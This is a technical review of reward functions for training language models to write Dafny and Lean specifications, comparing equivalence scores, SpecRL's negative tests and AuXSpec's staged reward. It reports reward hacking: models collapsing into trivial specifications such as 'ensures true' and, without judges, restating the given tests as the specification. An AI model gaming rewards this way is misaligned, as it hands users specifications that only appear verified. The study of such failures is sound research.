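For the second proof, a script writes a small checking method. It picks an arbitrary output, assumes that this output satisfies the specification, calls the program and asserts that the two results are equal. For the maximum postcondition of the running example, the check looks like this:

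```
method CheckLargestAt(a: array<int>) returns (p: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  p := *;                       // any value at all
  assume 0 <= p < a.Length;
  assume forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[p];
  var q := LargestAt(a);
  assert q == p;
}
```

The assertion fails because on [5,2,5] the arbitrary value `p` may be 2 while the scan returns 0, and both are positions of a largest element. The faithful specification therefore doesn't receive the score.

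Only one position can satisfy the first-position postcondition. If `p` and `q` both satisfied it and `p` came earlier, they would hold equal elements, but the postcondition forbids an equal element before `q`. Of the three postconditions, only this one passes, and it is the overspecified one.

Zeng and colleagues describe the assertion as a comparison with the program's output. But Dafny ignores a method's body when it checks a call, so all it knows about `q` is that `q` satisfies the postcondition too. What it really has to prove is that no input has two acceptable outputs:

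$$S(x, y) \land S(x, y') \;\Rightarrow\; y = y'$$

The program doesn't appear in this formula. Ordinary verification shows that the program's output is acceptable, and combining that with the formula gives S = P on every input that the precondition admits. *DafnyCert* also uses the formula as its definition of a strong specification. When a request leaves a choice open, the faithful specification fails the test whichever correct program comes with it.

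The score has an advantage over the subset reward here because it assumes the precondition, so it doesn't push a model to describe inputs outside the request, such as the empty array. But a precondition of `false` would satisfy both proofs, so a further check has to catch it.

A specification that computes the answer passes especially easily. If the postcondition sets the result equal to some function of the input, it follows immediately that any two results satisfying it are equal. Proving this from a declarative postcondition may take a long argument. Zeng and colleagues kept recursive definitions out of the specifications they generated for their own benchmark, but the score doesn't penalise such definitions.

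### An earlier test, by rewriting the code

In *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) had tried to test the same property without a proof. Clover checks whether a program, its specification and its English description agree. In one of its six checks, GPT-4 writes new code from only the specification and the method signature, with the method's name replaced by `foo`. Clover counts the specification as complete if the new code gives the same outputs as the original on five test inputs.

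Given the maximum postcondition, GPT-4 would probably write the usual left-to-right scan with `>`, which returns the same position as the original, so the faithful specification would pass. If GPT-4 wrote `>=` and one of the five inputs contained a tie, the specification would fail. The result depends partly on whether the model makes the same choice as the original programmer where the specification leaves one open.

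That makes the check more lenient than the equivalence score, both for deliberate choices and for real gaps. Sun and colleagues weakened the specifications of 60 programs to test whether Clover would reject them. When GPT-4 had one chance to rewrite each program, this check rejected only 43% of the weakened specifications. When it had ten chances and needed only one success to pass, the check rejected 27%. All six checks together rejected every weakened specification, mainly because another check compares the specification with one that GPT-4 derives from the English description.

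Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the code, the specification and the description each determine a single output for every input, and they built their dataset, CloverBench, to meet this assumption. If a correct specification leaves only one output, no stronger postcondition can verify on the same inputs, so all their altered specifications for unchanged code were too weak. Clover's perfect rejection rate therefore doesn't show whether Clover would reject specifications that are too strong.

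### Which specifications failed, and why

Zeng and colleagues applied the equivalence score to three existing benchmarks. In DafnySynthesis, a set of simple programming exercises, 76.22% of the specifications passed. The pass rate was 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench, which wasn't designed to test whether specifications are complete. They see these results as evidence of a serious quality problem in specifications that other researchers had treated as correct.

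A failure has at least three possible causes, though. The specification may have a real gap, it may leave a choice to the programmer by design, or Dafny may fail to find the proof. The CloverBench results suggest that the third cause matters, since nearly 39% of the specifications failed even though all of them were written to determine a unique output. Some of those may contain gaps that their authors overlooked, but the raw percentages don't show which failures come from gaps and which from failed proofs.

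More detail is available for 50 expert-written programs in DafnySynthesis. Fourteen failed, two of them because the program itself didn't verify or the verifier timed out. Zeng and colleagues describe the other twelve specifications as ambiguous and don't consider whether any of the ambiguity was intended. The specifications don't record their authors' reasons either, but the method names and preconditions give some indication:

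| Method | What the specification left open | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `IsSorted`, `IsPerfectSquare`, `IsSublist` | The same answer for every input was acceptable | Real gap |
| `FindFirstOccurrence` | Later occurrences and meaningless positions | Real gap |
| `LastPosition` | "Not found" was always acceptable | Real gap |
| `ReverseUptoK` and one other | The length of the array | Probably an artefact of the check |
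| `FindFirstOdd`, `FindFirstRepeatedChar` | The second output when the search finds nothing | Choice that doesn't matter |
| `SecondSmallest` | Whether a repeated minimum counts as the second smallest | Unclear request |
| `DissimilarElements`, `FindEvenNumbers` | The order of the results | Probably a free choice, alongside real gaps |

The first five make a good case for exact matching. The specification of `IsPerfectSquare` allowed a program to answer "no" every time, which ordinary verification can't detect. `LastPosition` is more striking because its code was wrong. The loop stopped one step early and never checked the last element, so a search for 3 in the array [3] reported that 3 was absent. The program still verified because its postcondition allowed "not found" for any input. Zeng and colleagues found the bug while repairing the specification.

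They also list the omitted array length as a gap, but no program could exploit the omission, because `ReverseUptoK` changes an existing array and a Dafny array can't change its length. It would be a gap for a method that returns a new sequence, which could have any length. The check probably compares two arbitrary arrays, so the proof would need the length condition even though it excludes no real behaviour.

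In other cases, the repair itself introduced overspecification. `FindFirstOdd` returns a flag that says whether the array contains an odd number and, if so, the position of the first one. When there is none, the flag is false and the position means nothing. To make the specification pass, Zeng and colleagues added a postcondition requiring the position in that case to equal the array's length, which is the value the loop variable happens to end with. A program that returns −1 with the false flag satisfies the original specification but violates the repaired one.

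The repaired specification of `SecondSmallest` may require the wrong answer. For [1,1,2], the original specification allowed both 1 (counting the repeated 1 twice) and 2 (counting it once). The program returns 1, so the new postcondition requires 1. Yet the precondition requires the array to contain an element other than the minimum, which makes little sense unless the author meant the second smallest distinct value, here 2. If so, the program has a bug that the original specification was too weak to expose and the repaired one requires.

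`FindEvenNumbers` has both kinds of looseness. Its specification requires the result to contain every even number in the array and nothing else. For the array [2,4] it allows [4,2], which is fine if the user doesn't care about order, but it also allows [2,2,2,4], which few users would accept. Zeng and colleagues mention only the order. A better specification would fix how often each number appears and leave the order free, but it would still fail the equivalence score.

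So in at least three of the twelve, and probably five, the looseness concerned something the request may well have left open. Clover found the same issue in these 50 programs and excluded two because their descriptions didn't determine a unique output. The equivalence score is valuable as a diagnostic because a person can look at each failure and decide whether it matters. As a reward, it would penalise every failure equally, and even the people repairing these specifications by hand wrote arbitrary values into them.

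### Bringing the request back in

Zeng and colleagues recognize that a postcondition can match a program perfectly even when the program is wrong. In one of their examples, the request is to count the valid ways of arranging players in a tournament. The generated code returns 2^(n − 1) for n players, and the postcondition requires exactly that value. But this formula counts the ways the matches of a fixed tournament could turn out, not the ways to arrange the players.

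Their full evaluation therefore has a second step. Grok-4 translates the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and Claude 4 judges whether the translation is equivalent to the request. The judge gave the tournament specification 5 points out of 100, but the explanation printed with that verdict is about ski resort revenues, so the example is poor evidence of how well the judge reasons.

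Even with an accurate judge, no specification can pass both steps for a request that allows several outputs. When Ann asks for the position of a largest element, the maximum postcondition matches her request but fails the equivalence score. The first-position postcondition earns the score but adds a condition she didn't ask for, which an accurate judge should notice.

There is little evidence yet of what happens when models optimise for such a match. On the synthetic problems in *VeriEquivBench*, where models write both the code and the specification, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem. A model that writes both can make them match by choosing an easier program, and Zeng and colleagues found that the matching pairs often contained simplified programs that didn't do what the user had asked.

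Zeng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on specifications for given programs with the subset reward from Re:Form, using deliberately incomplete specifications as the references. On the validation problems, 54% of the trained model's specifications satisfied the superiority criterion, but almost none earned the equivalence score. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the starting model had learned from programs that were too simple and that it explored too little. The binary reward may also have contributed, since strengthening a specification that already implied the reference earned no further reward.

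On these harder problems, rewarding a specification for clearing a low floor didn't lead to S = P, but a specification could still be overspecified without reaching that point. For example, the first-position postcondition without its maximum clause would clear a floor set by the range postcondition and still fail the equivalence score. On [5,2,5], it rejects a right answer and accepts a wrong one.

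## Rewards for rejecting wrong outputs

A reward can also measure strength by counting how many wrong outputs a specification rejects. This gives partial credit, and a model can keep earning more reward after it has matched a reference specification. But it is difficult to know which outputs are wrong. SpecRL, the training method of Huang and colleagues, counts an output as wrong if the given program doesn't return it.

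Testing whether a specification rejects wrong outputs began as a way to grade specifications. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) altered the expected output of a test and checked whether the specification still accepted it. One task asks for the elements that two arrays share. For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] these are 4 and 5, but a specification written by GPT-4 also accepted [4] alone. It required every returned element to be shared, but didn't require the program to return every shared element. Human reviewers had labelled this specification strong, but it scored only 0.6 on the altered outputs.

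### How SpecRL builds its tests

Huang and colleagues reuse the Dafny programs from Re:Form, including their reference specifications. For one method in each file, a script turns the reference specification into a function that returns true or false for any input and output. With the maximum postcondition as the reference, the function for the running example would be:

```
predicate SpecCheck(a: array<int>, p: int)
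  reads a
{
  a.Length > 0 ==>
    (0 <= p < a.Length &&
     forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[p])
}
```

A language model then proposes inputs, and the pipeline runs the method on them to see what it returns. The model also proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs, such as values that are off by one or that a careless specification might allow. Each input paired with a wrong output is a negative test. The pipeline runs `SpecCheck` on all the negative tests, and a second model looks for weaknesses that the tests missed. If it finds any, the pipeline generates more tests for them.

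All of this happens once, before training. During training, the model receives only the program, without the tests, the reference or any description of what the program is for.

The method works only for specifications that can run, so Huang and colleagues drop programs whose specifications use unbounded quantifiers or functions that exist only for proofs. The verifier could check the negative tests without running the specification, but on ten sample programs that took eight times as long.

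### The reward and its safeguards

The reward has four stages, and a candidate must pass each one to reach the next:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains a Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies the program | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects negative tests | 0.50 × rejection rate |

A candidate that compiles but doesn't verify earns 0.20. One that verifies earns between 0.50 and 1.00, depending on how many negative tests it rejects.

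Two safeguards set the whole reward to zero. The first applies if the candidate changes the code or the method signature, or uses `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. The second applies to trivial specifications such as `ensures true`, `ensures x == x` and `requires false`. These would otherwise earn 0.50, and Huang and colleagues report that the model quickly collapsed into writing them without this safeguard. The reward has no corresponding penalty for a specification that is too strong.

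### How the faithful specification loses

Suppose the negative tests for the running example all use the input [5,2,5], for which the left-to-right scan returns 0. The altered outputs are 1, 2 and 7. If all three postconditions verify, they earn the following rewards, and the last column shows their advantages in a training group of three:

| Postcondition | Outputs rejected | Rejection rate | Total reward | Advantage |
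|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 7 | 1/3 | 0.67 | −1.22 |
| Maximum | 1, 7 | 2/3 | 0.83 | 0 |
| First-position | 1, 2, 7 | 3/3 | 1.00 | +1.22 |

Output 2 is correct, but it counts as wrong because the scan never returns it. As a result, training reinforces the overspecified postcondition and not the faithful one.

Huang and colleagues use groups of eight, and the effect depends on the other candidates in the group. Early in training, many candidates fail and pull the average down. For example, a group might contain two candidates that compile but don't verify (with an advantage of −1.62 each), two with the range postcondition (+0.04), three with the faithful maximum postcondition (+0.64) and one with the overspecified first-position postcondition (+1.23). Training then reinforces the faithful specification, but only about half as much as the overspecified one. Later, a group might contain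 seven maximum postconditions and one first-position postcondition. Each faithful candidate now gets −0.38 and the overspecified one gets +2.65. Training therefore pushes a model that has learned to write faithful specifications strongly away from them the first time it produces a stricter one.

Harder proofs discourage overspecification less under SpecRL than under the subset reward of Yan and colleagues. With invented success rates of 95% for proving the maximum postcondition and 80% for the first-position one, the subset reward favoured the faithful specification. With the same rates and the three tests above, SpecRL's expected rewards are about 0.80 for the faithful specification and 0.84 for the overspecified one. SpecRL favours the overspecified one whenever the model can prove it more than about 79% as often as the faithful one.

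The difference in reward comes from a single mislabelled test. If the altered outputs were 1, 7 and −1, the maximum and first-position postconditions would both earn 1.00, and the reward would not favor adding the extra condition. So the size of the problem depends on how often correct outputs end up among the negative tests.

### Correct outputs among the negative tests

SpecRL's pipeline is more likely to treat correct outputs as wrong when the reference specification is good. It searches for altered outputs that the reference still accepts, because an output that the reference rejects doesn't reveal a weakness in the reference. If the reference is weak, many of these outputs are wrong. But a faithful reference accepts only what the request allows, so any altered output it accepts is a correct answer that the program happens not to return.

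One version of the paper adds that after each round of improvement, the pipeline keeps the test suite in which the reference rejects a smaller share of answers. If the reference is faithful, this rule favours suites with a larger share of mislabelled answers.

A model asked for wrong outputs may well avoid obviously right ones, so this doesn't tell us how often right outputs are treated as wrong. Huang and colleagues give no count. The closest figure comes from *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026), a benchmark of postconditions for Python and Java methods. It tests postconditions against mutants, which are copies of a method with a small defect added. One method, `k_closest`, returns the k points closest to a given point. Two of its mutants returned a different but equally good list, and failed a test that expected one particular answer.

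Zhang and Zhai removed both mutants, which were 2 of the 2,957 in the Python methods whose postconditions experts completed by hand. This suggests that such cases are rare in ordinary code, but the true number could be higher. The experts were trying to make each postcondition reject every mutant, so they would mainly have noticed a correct mutant if the postcondition still accepted it. If an overspecified postcondition rejected one, that would have looked like a success. The mutants also came from changes to the code, while SpecRL looks directly for outputs that a specification accepts.

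How outputs are altered also matters. Lahiri notes that [5,4] is as good an answer as [4,5] in the shared-elements task, yet the formal definition counts every changed output as wrong. The tool could never have produced [5,4], though, because it altered arrays only by dropping or inserting an element. A language model generating plausible alternatives could easily produce it. Lahiri also considered requiring a specification to allow only the expected output, but objected that this is too strong when several outputs are acceptable.

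*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* labels outputs in much the same way. It runs altered versions of standard solutions and records a negative test whenever an altered version's output differs from the original's, which produced 1,640 negative tests for 164 problems. However, the paper also says that a specification should not depend on any particular implementation.

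*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* is more careful about its assumption. It defines a set of intended outputs for each input, then explicitly assumes that the set has one member before searching for wrong outputs. This assumption is reasonable for many programming exercises. Huang and colleagues assume only that the program is deterministic, which is true of the scan even when the request accepts any position of a maximum.

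*SWE-Proof* (2026) takes each differing program that satisfies a specification and runs it on the task's own tests. If the program passes, it counts as a legitimate alternative instead of evidence that the specification is weak. SpecRL lacks this check and couldn't simply copy it, because its training programs come without separate tests of what a user wanted.

### Inputs that nobody asked about

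Negative tests can also reward a model for specifying behavior on inputs the request doesn't cover. SpecRL calls for test inputs near or beyond the limits of the reference precondition. `SpecCheck` is true whenever a specification's own precondition fails, so a specification that excludes an input accepts every output for it and loses a point for each negative test on that input.

The paper's main example is the array-maximum method from earlier, called `Max`, which works on natural numbers and returns −1 for an empty array. Four negative tests pair [3,1,4,1,5] with 14, 100 and 3, and the empty array with 99. These are the rewards for three specifications that could all verify:

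| Specification of `Max` | Tests rejected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| For non-empty arrays, no element exceeds the result | 1/4 | 0.625 |
| For non-empty arrays, the result is also an element | 3/4 | 0.875 |
| The same, plus −1 for an empty array | 4/4 | 1.000 |

The increase from 0.625 to 0.875 is a clear improvement because the second specification rules out answers such as 100. The benefit of the last increase is less clear. Huang and colleagues call the third specification complete, but it is overspecified for a user who asked only about non-empty arrays.

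There is a good argument for the third specification in this case. The code has a separate line that returns −1, which can't be an element of the array, so the programmer probably meant it as a signal. The scan in the running example, by contrast, returns 0 on an empty array only because `p` starts at 0. A negative test pairing the empty array with 7 would still reward a model for requiring that 0, in the same way that a model is rewarded for requiring the −1 in `Max`.

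The third specification is better as a description of one program, and Huang and colleagues don't claim to infer intent that is missing from the code. The problem arises when people use such a description to decide which other programs are acceptable.

### Results on four model sizes

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, starting from versions that Yan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Dafny. They trained on 4,396 programs and used another 274 to choose the best version of each model. They then tested the models on 232 programs from a separate collection, each with several functions that call one another.

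For comparison, they trained the same models with a Re:Form-style reward. It kept the first three stages and replaced the negative tests with the pass-or-fail subset reward. These are the averages over eight attempts per program, with the rejection rate counted over all attempts, including those that don't verify:

| Model | Verifies: fine-tuned | Verifies: Re:Form-style | Verifies: SpecRL | Rejection rate: fine-tuned | Rejection rate: Re:Form-style | Rejection rate: SpecRL |
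|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.19% | 2.86% | 3.61% | 16.73% | 16.96% | 18.99% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.72% | 3.07% | 4.42% | 17.80% | 19.51% | 22.24% |
| 3 billion | 3.77% | 6.63% | 8.03% | 17.14% | 17.82% | 22.69% |
| 7 billion | 5.44% | 7.81% | 10.40% | 18.15% | 17.58% | 24.30% |

SpecRL has the highest verification and rejection rates at every size. Its largest model also did well against much bigger general-purpose models. GPT-5.1 verified slightly more often, at 11.10%, but had a rejection rate of 19.60%. The abstract reports a 50% relative improvement in verification over fine-tuning. This is the increase in the number of programs that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, from 26 to 39 of the 232.

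Part of the improvement in the table's rejection rates comes from better syntax. A specification that doesn't compile counts as rejecting nothing, and reinforcement learning made the models much better at writing code that compiles. If we divide each rejection rate by the share of specifications that compiled, SpecRL raises the result from 27% to 31% for the largest model and lowers it from 28% to 25% for the smallest.

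A bigger problem is that the rejection rate includes specifications that compile but don't verify. Only 10.40% of the largest model's specifications verified, so they can account for at most 10.40 percentage points of its 24.30% rejection rate. The rest comes from specifications that Dafny couldn't prove, some of which may be false for the program they describe. A false specification can easily have a high rejection rate. For example, `ensures false` rejects every output.

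Huang and colleagues also report how often a specification was provably at least as strong as the reference. For the largest model, the rate was 2.93% after fine-tuning, 3.02% with the Re:Form-style reward and 5.87% with SpecRL. This confirms that SpecRL produces stronger specifications, but the measure, like the subset reward, gives full credit to overspecified specifications.

The paper reports no test of whether the trained models' specifications accept other correct programs, so we can't determine from the experiment how much of the added strength is overspecification. Such a test would require a second correct program for each task. Someone would first have to decide what that program is allowed to do, because the training programs have no accompanying requests.

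### What the verification gate protects

SpecRL gives the strength reward only to specifications that verify, a rule known as a verification gate. To find out how much it matters, Huang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the verification stage, so that any specification that compiled could earn points for rejecting negative tests. They also tried removing the negative tests:

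| Training | Verifies | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full SpecRL reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without negative tests | 4.15% | 19.11% |
| Without verification | 1.56% | 29.42% |

Without verification, the rejection rate rose well above that of the full method, while the share of specifications that verified fell below its level before reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues conclude that these specifications may fit the program's behaviour better but are rarely provable. They could also fit it worse, because a model rewarded only for rejecting outputs is not penalised for rejecting the program's own output too.

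The verification rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A true specification also fails verification if the model leaves out the invariants needed to prove it, and training without the verification stage gave the model little incentive to write them. Checking the trained model's specifications against the program's actual outputs would help separate the two cases, but the paper doesn't report this check.

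With the gate in place, a specification that rejects the given program's result on any input loses both the verification reward and the strength reward, because a proof covers every input. But a specification can, without losing either reward, reject another correct program that returns different results. For example, the first-position postcondition rejects the version of the scan that uses `>=` and still earns the full reward, because Dafny checked only the original.

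### Where the added strength is useful

Much of what SpecRL rewards is still useful. The paper's case study is `findItem`, a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and returns whether it found one. The reference specification requires a matching item to exist if the answer is "found", but places no condition on the answer "not found", so a method that always returned "not found" would satisfy it.

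Of the eight negative tests, two report a match that doesn't exist and six miss one that does. In three of those six, the match is in the first position. The reference specification rejects only the two false matches. The model trained with the Re:Form-style reward added a condition for a match in the first position, which raised its score to 5/8. Its specification was then already stronger than the reference, so the pass-or-fail reward didn't increase for strengthening it further. SpecRL's model wrote that the answer is "found" exactly when a matching item exists anywhere in the list, which rejected all eight wrong outputs.

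Their total rewards under SpecRL would be 0.625, 0.8125 and 1.00, which is the right order. For any list and name, only one answer, yes or no, is correct. The pipeline therefore can't count a second correct answer as wrong, and the strongest specification is also the faithful one. For tasks like this, partial credit is an advantage over a reward that stops at the reference.

Such gaps also appear in specifications that people have reviewed. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. Negative tests showed that 60 of the 854 postconditions that could be run were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 for each if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted [−9,−8], which cannot be a pair of positions. At least two experts also reviewed each specification, partly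 to remove constraints that came from one implementation, but nobody does this for the specifications a model writes during SpecRL training.

Strong specifications also help to verify the rest of a program, since Dafny ignores a method's body when it checks a call. For example, a caller may need to know that the result of `Max` is an element of the array. Dafny can't prove this if the specification guarantees only that no element is larger than the result, even though the code of `Max` is correct.

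Huang and colleagues use this to explain why SpecRL improved verification as well as strength. The result at 7 billion parameters fits their explanation, since about 193 of 1,856 attempts verified with SpecRL, compared with 145 for the Re:Form-style reward. But the ablation at 1.5 billion parameters gives it little support. Removing the negative tests lowered the verification rate only from 4.42% to 4.15%, a difference of about five attempts. With eight attempts per program, the model solved 17 programs when trained with the full reward and 16 when trained without negative tests. Most of the gain over fine-tuning at this size remained when they were removed.

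How much a stronger postcondition helps callers also depends on which details they use. If a caller only needs the value at the position returned by `LargestAt` to be the largest in the array, the maximum postcondition is enough, and the first-position condition adds nothing to the proof. But a program that awards a prize to the earliest of several equal entries depends on how the scan breaks ties, and Dafny can't verify it without the stronger postcondition. Such a program is evidence that someone wanted the first position, which neither the scan nor the negative tests could show.

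## Specifications that repeat the tests or compute the answer

In AuXSpec, Wang and colleagues train models on problem descriptions and tests. The model is never given a program, so it can't just describe one. But it can still take other shortcuts, either by repeating the answers given in the tests or by writing out an algorithm that computes the answer.

### One postcondition in two forms

Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any block of neighbouring elements in a non-empty list. For [2,−1,3] the answer is 4, the sum of the whole list. A declarative postcondition states what makes the answer `r` correct:

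```
def spec (xs : List Int) (r : Int) : Prop :=
  (∃ a b c : List Int, xs = a ++ b ++ c ∧ b ≠ [] ∧ b.sum = r) ∧
  (∀ a b c : List Int, xs = a ++ b ++ c → b ≠ [] → b.sum ≤ r)
```

In Lean, `++` joins lists, so `b` is a block of `xs`. The first condition requires that some non-empty block has sum `r`, and the second requires that no block has a larger sum.

Lean can't run this as it stands, because `a`, `b` and `c` range over infinitely many lists. The executable postcondition that AuXSpec pairs with it, here called `check`, could instead list all the blocks of `xs` and compare their sums with `r`. The theorem that the two forms agree, called the equivalence theorem, looks like this:

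```
theorem check_iff_spec (xs : List Int) (r : Int)
    (h : isValidInput xs) : check xs r ↔ spec xs r := by sorry
```

Earlier methods for Lean turned each test into a separate theorem and tried to prove it. When the specification is executable, Lean can run the tests instead, which takes little enough compute to use them as a training reward.

Lean can sometimes derive the executable form itself. One problem is to decide whether a list has a block of at least two elements whose sum is a multiple of k. The declarative version requires a start, an end and an integer n such that the block's sum is n times k. Lean can't try every n, so the pipeline supplied a condition that limits the start and end to the length of the list and tests for divisibility, along with a proof that this condition is equivalent to the original. Lean could then build the rest of the executable form. Of the 1,958 executable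 forms that a model wrote separately, 1,607 work by listing candidates.

In the theorem, `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Wang and colleagues leave it there during training because proofs for separately written forms have a median length of 112 lines. After training, they took one accepted specification per problem from each of their two models and proved the theorem for 99.2% of these specifications. But two forms that repeat the same list of test answers also agree, so proving the theorem doesn't rule out that shortcut.

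### Passing the tests by repeating them

The problems in the dataset come from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and each has nine tests. Three pair a valid input with its correct output, three are invalid inputs, and three pair a valid input with an incorrect output. The prompt contains all nine, and the model has to include them in its file as checks that Lean runs during compilation.

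The postcondition therefore has to give the right verdict on only six input-output pairs. This one would do so for the block task if its three correct pairs were the ones listed:

```
def spec (xs : List Int) (r : Int) : Prop :=
  (xs, r) ∈ [([2, -1, 3], 4), ([1, -2, 3], 3), ([-5], -5)]
```

The specification accepts only the three correct outputs. It is an extreme case of overspecification because no program can satisfy it. On the list [7], for example, it rejects every possible output, including the correct answer, 7.

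A model could also write a specification that requires the listed answers on the three tested inputs and accepts any output on all others. That specification passes the same tests but is extremely weak. So a specification that copies the tests can be too strong or too weak, depending on what it requires for untested inputs.

### Declarative, enumerative and tautological specifications

Wang and colleagues use a language model as a judge to sort specifications into three classes. The first postcondition for the block task is declarative, because it states the condition in the problem description and quantifies over the objects the description mentions. An enumerative specification states the same condition over a list of candidates that it builds itself:

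```
def blocks (xs : List Int) : List (List Int) :=
  (xs.tails.flatMap List.inits).filter (· ≠ [])

def spec (xs : List Int) (r : Int) : Prop :=
  r ∈ (blocks xs).map List.sum ∧
  ∀ s ∈ (blocks xs).map List.sum, s ≤ r
```

A tautological specification solves the problem and requires `r` to equal the result:

```
def step (s : Int × Int) (x : Int) : Int × Int :=
  let here := max x (s.1 + x)
  (here, max s.2 here)

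def spec (xs : List Int) (r : Int) : Prop :=
  r = (xs.tail.foldl step (xs.head!, xs.head!)).2
```

This is a standard algorithm that goes through the list once. It tracks the best sum of a block ending at the current element and the best sum found so far.

On non-empty lists, all three versions allow the same behaviours. The tautological one has the same faults as the earlier recursive `Largest` specification, and it also gives the solution to whoever writes the code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls giving away the solution in this way specification leakage.

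The enumerative version is correct only if its list of candidates is complete. If `blocks` left out the whole list as a block, the specification would require 3 for [2,−1,3] and reject the correct answer, 4. The same code is suitable as the executable form, because the equivalence theorem would expose a missing candidate. When the code is the main postcondition, there is no simpler statement to check it against.

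Whether a specification is tautological also depends on the request. If the problem description prescribes a formula or a sequence of steps, a postcondition that follows it states the problem. When building the dataset, Wang and colleagues identified such problems by a majority vote of three language model calls and exempted them from the tautology check.

### The staged reward

The reward depends on the first check that a specification fails. Wang and colleagues trained models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, first by fine-tuning them on examples and then by reinforcement learning. These are the main outcomes for specifications over the whole reinforcement-learning run, including attempts to repair earlier failures:

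| Outcome | Reward | Share, 27 billion | Share, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable code | 0 | 0.30% | 1.70% |
| Special-cases or copies the tests | 0 | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| Does not compile | 0.1 | 29.16% | 38.70% |
| Fails a test | 0.2 | 17.01% | 18.12% |
| Changes a given test | 0.1 | 0.96% | 0.68% |
| Tautological | 0.1 | 7.67% | 8.46% |
| Fails the quality judges | 0.4 | 17.18% | 10.95% |
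| Enumerative but otherwise accepted | 0.4 | 1.89% | 2.14% |
| Passes everything | 1 | 24.68% | 17.96% |

One of the quality judges compares the specification with the problem description. It looks for wrong answers that the specification accepts and correct answers that the specification rejects, and must give a concrete example of each fault. The reward therefore explicitly checks for overspecification, which SpecRL's reward does not, but the check is only as reliable as the judge.

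A tautological specification earns less than one that fails a test, even though it has passed every test, because training compares each candidate's reward with the group's average. Suppose that in a group of 16, six candidates don't compile, five fail a test, two are tautological and three fail the quality judges. If tautological specifications earn 0.1, the average is about 0.19, so training discourages them and slightly encourages the candidates that failed a test, which earn 0.2. If tautological specifications earned 0.3, the average would be about 0.21, and training would encourage them and discourage the candidates that failed a test.

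Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they recalculated the advantages from their training runs. At a value of 0.3, tautological specifications had a positive advantage in groups where no candidate passed everything. At 0.1, their average advantage was negative however many candidates passed. The choice matters because between 29% and 52% of the specification-writing groups had no passing candidate throughout the larger model's training. Because the recalculation keeps the model's outputs fixed, it shows which way each update would push the model, but not what a model trained with 0.3 would eventually have written.

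Enumerative specifications receive a reward of 0.4 because they already state the right condition. With this reward, their advantage is positive when fewer than three of the 16 candidates pass and negative otherwise. With the full reward, it would have stayed positive until 14 passed. In the larger model's run, enumerative specifications fell from 17.0% of otherwise accepted specifications to 2.8%. During training, 74.1% of the larger model's attempts to repair an enumerative specification produced a declarative one that passed everything.

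### Training without the judges

To find out what the judges contribute, Wang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model without them, so any specification that passed the tests earned the full reward. They evaluated it on AuXSpec-Test, a set of 300 problems kept out of training, where a specification must pass both the tests and the judges. They also evaluated it on *VERINA*, which has its own reference specifications and is scored without these judges.

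The table gives the share of single attempts that passed. The model always sees the tests on AuXSpec-Test, while the last three columns compare its results on the other benchmark with and without tests in the prompt:

| Training | Step | AuXSpec-Test | No tests in prompt | Tests in prompt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 10.1% | 34.9% | 37.3% | 2.4 |
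| Without judges | 50 | 15.1% | 48.9% | 46.7% | −2.2 |
| Without judges | 100 | 35.8% | 63.4% | 75.0% | 11.6 |
| Without judges | 125 | 31.6% | 63.9% | 82.1% | 18.2 |
| Without judges | 150 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 88.4% | 36.4 |
| Full recipe | 70 | 21.8% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 0.3 |
| Full recipe | 140 | 34.9% | 67.3% | 71.7% | 4.4 |
| Full recipe | 210 | 46.7% | 73.4% | 84.8% | 11.4 |
| Full recipe | 434 | 58.6% | 73.7% | 87.0% | 13.3 |

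Without the judges, the training reward kept rising, and in steps 141 to 150 it accepted 84.7% of the model's specifications. But the pass rate on AuXSpec-Test fell from 35.8% at step 100 to 20.0% at step 150. The share of tautological specifications there rose from 1.9% at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. Wang and colleagues report that the model had learned to restate the given tests as the specification.

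The shortcut appeared late in training. At step 100, the model trained without judges had seen 3,030 problems and did about as well on AuXSpec-Test as the model trained with the full recipe did after 4,162 problems. An experiment that stopped there would have suggested that the judges were unnecessary.

Taken alone, the drop on AuXSpec-Test could overstate the damage, because one of the benchmark's judges rejects tautological specifications. That judge fails a correct specification written as an algorithm, just as it fails a list of copied answers. The results on the other benchmark are better evidence that the specifications got worse in content and not just in style.

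### What the gap between the scores reveals

When the prompt includes the tests, a specification can pass by repeating them, because the benchmark uses the same cases for scoring. Without the tests, the model has to work out the condition from the description. Copying therefore raises only the score with tests in the prompt, which at step 150 was 36.4 points higher than the score without them.

Researchers use a similar comparison to detect programs written to pass particular tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests and kept another hidden. They measured reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score without doing the intended task, as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. The hidden tests only combine features the agent was asked to build, so a program that does what the user asked should pass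 both sets.

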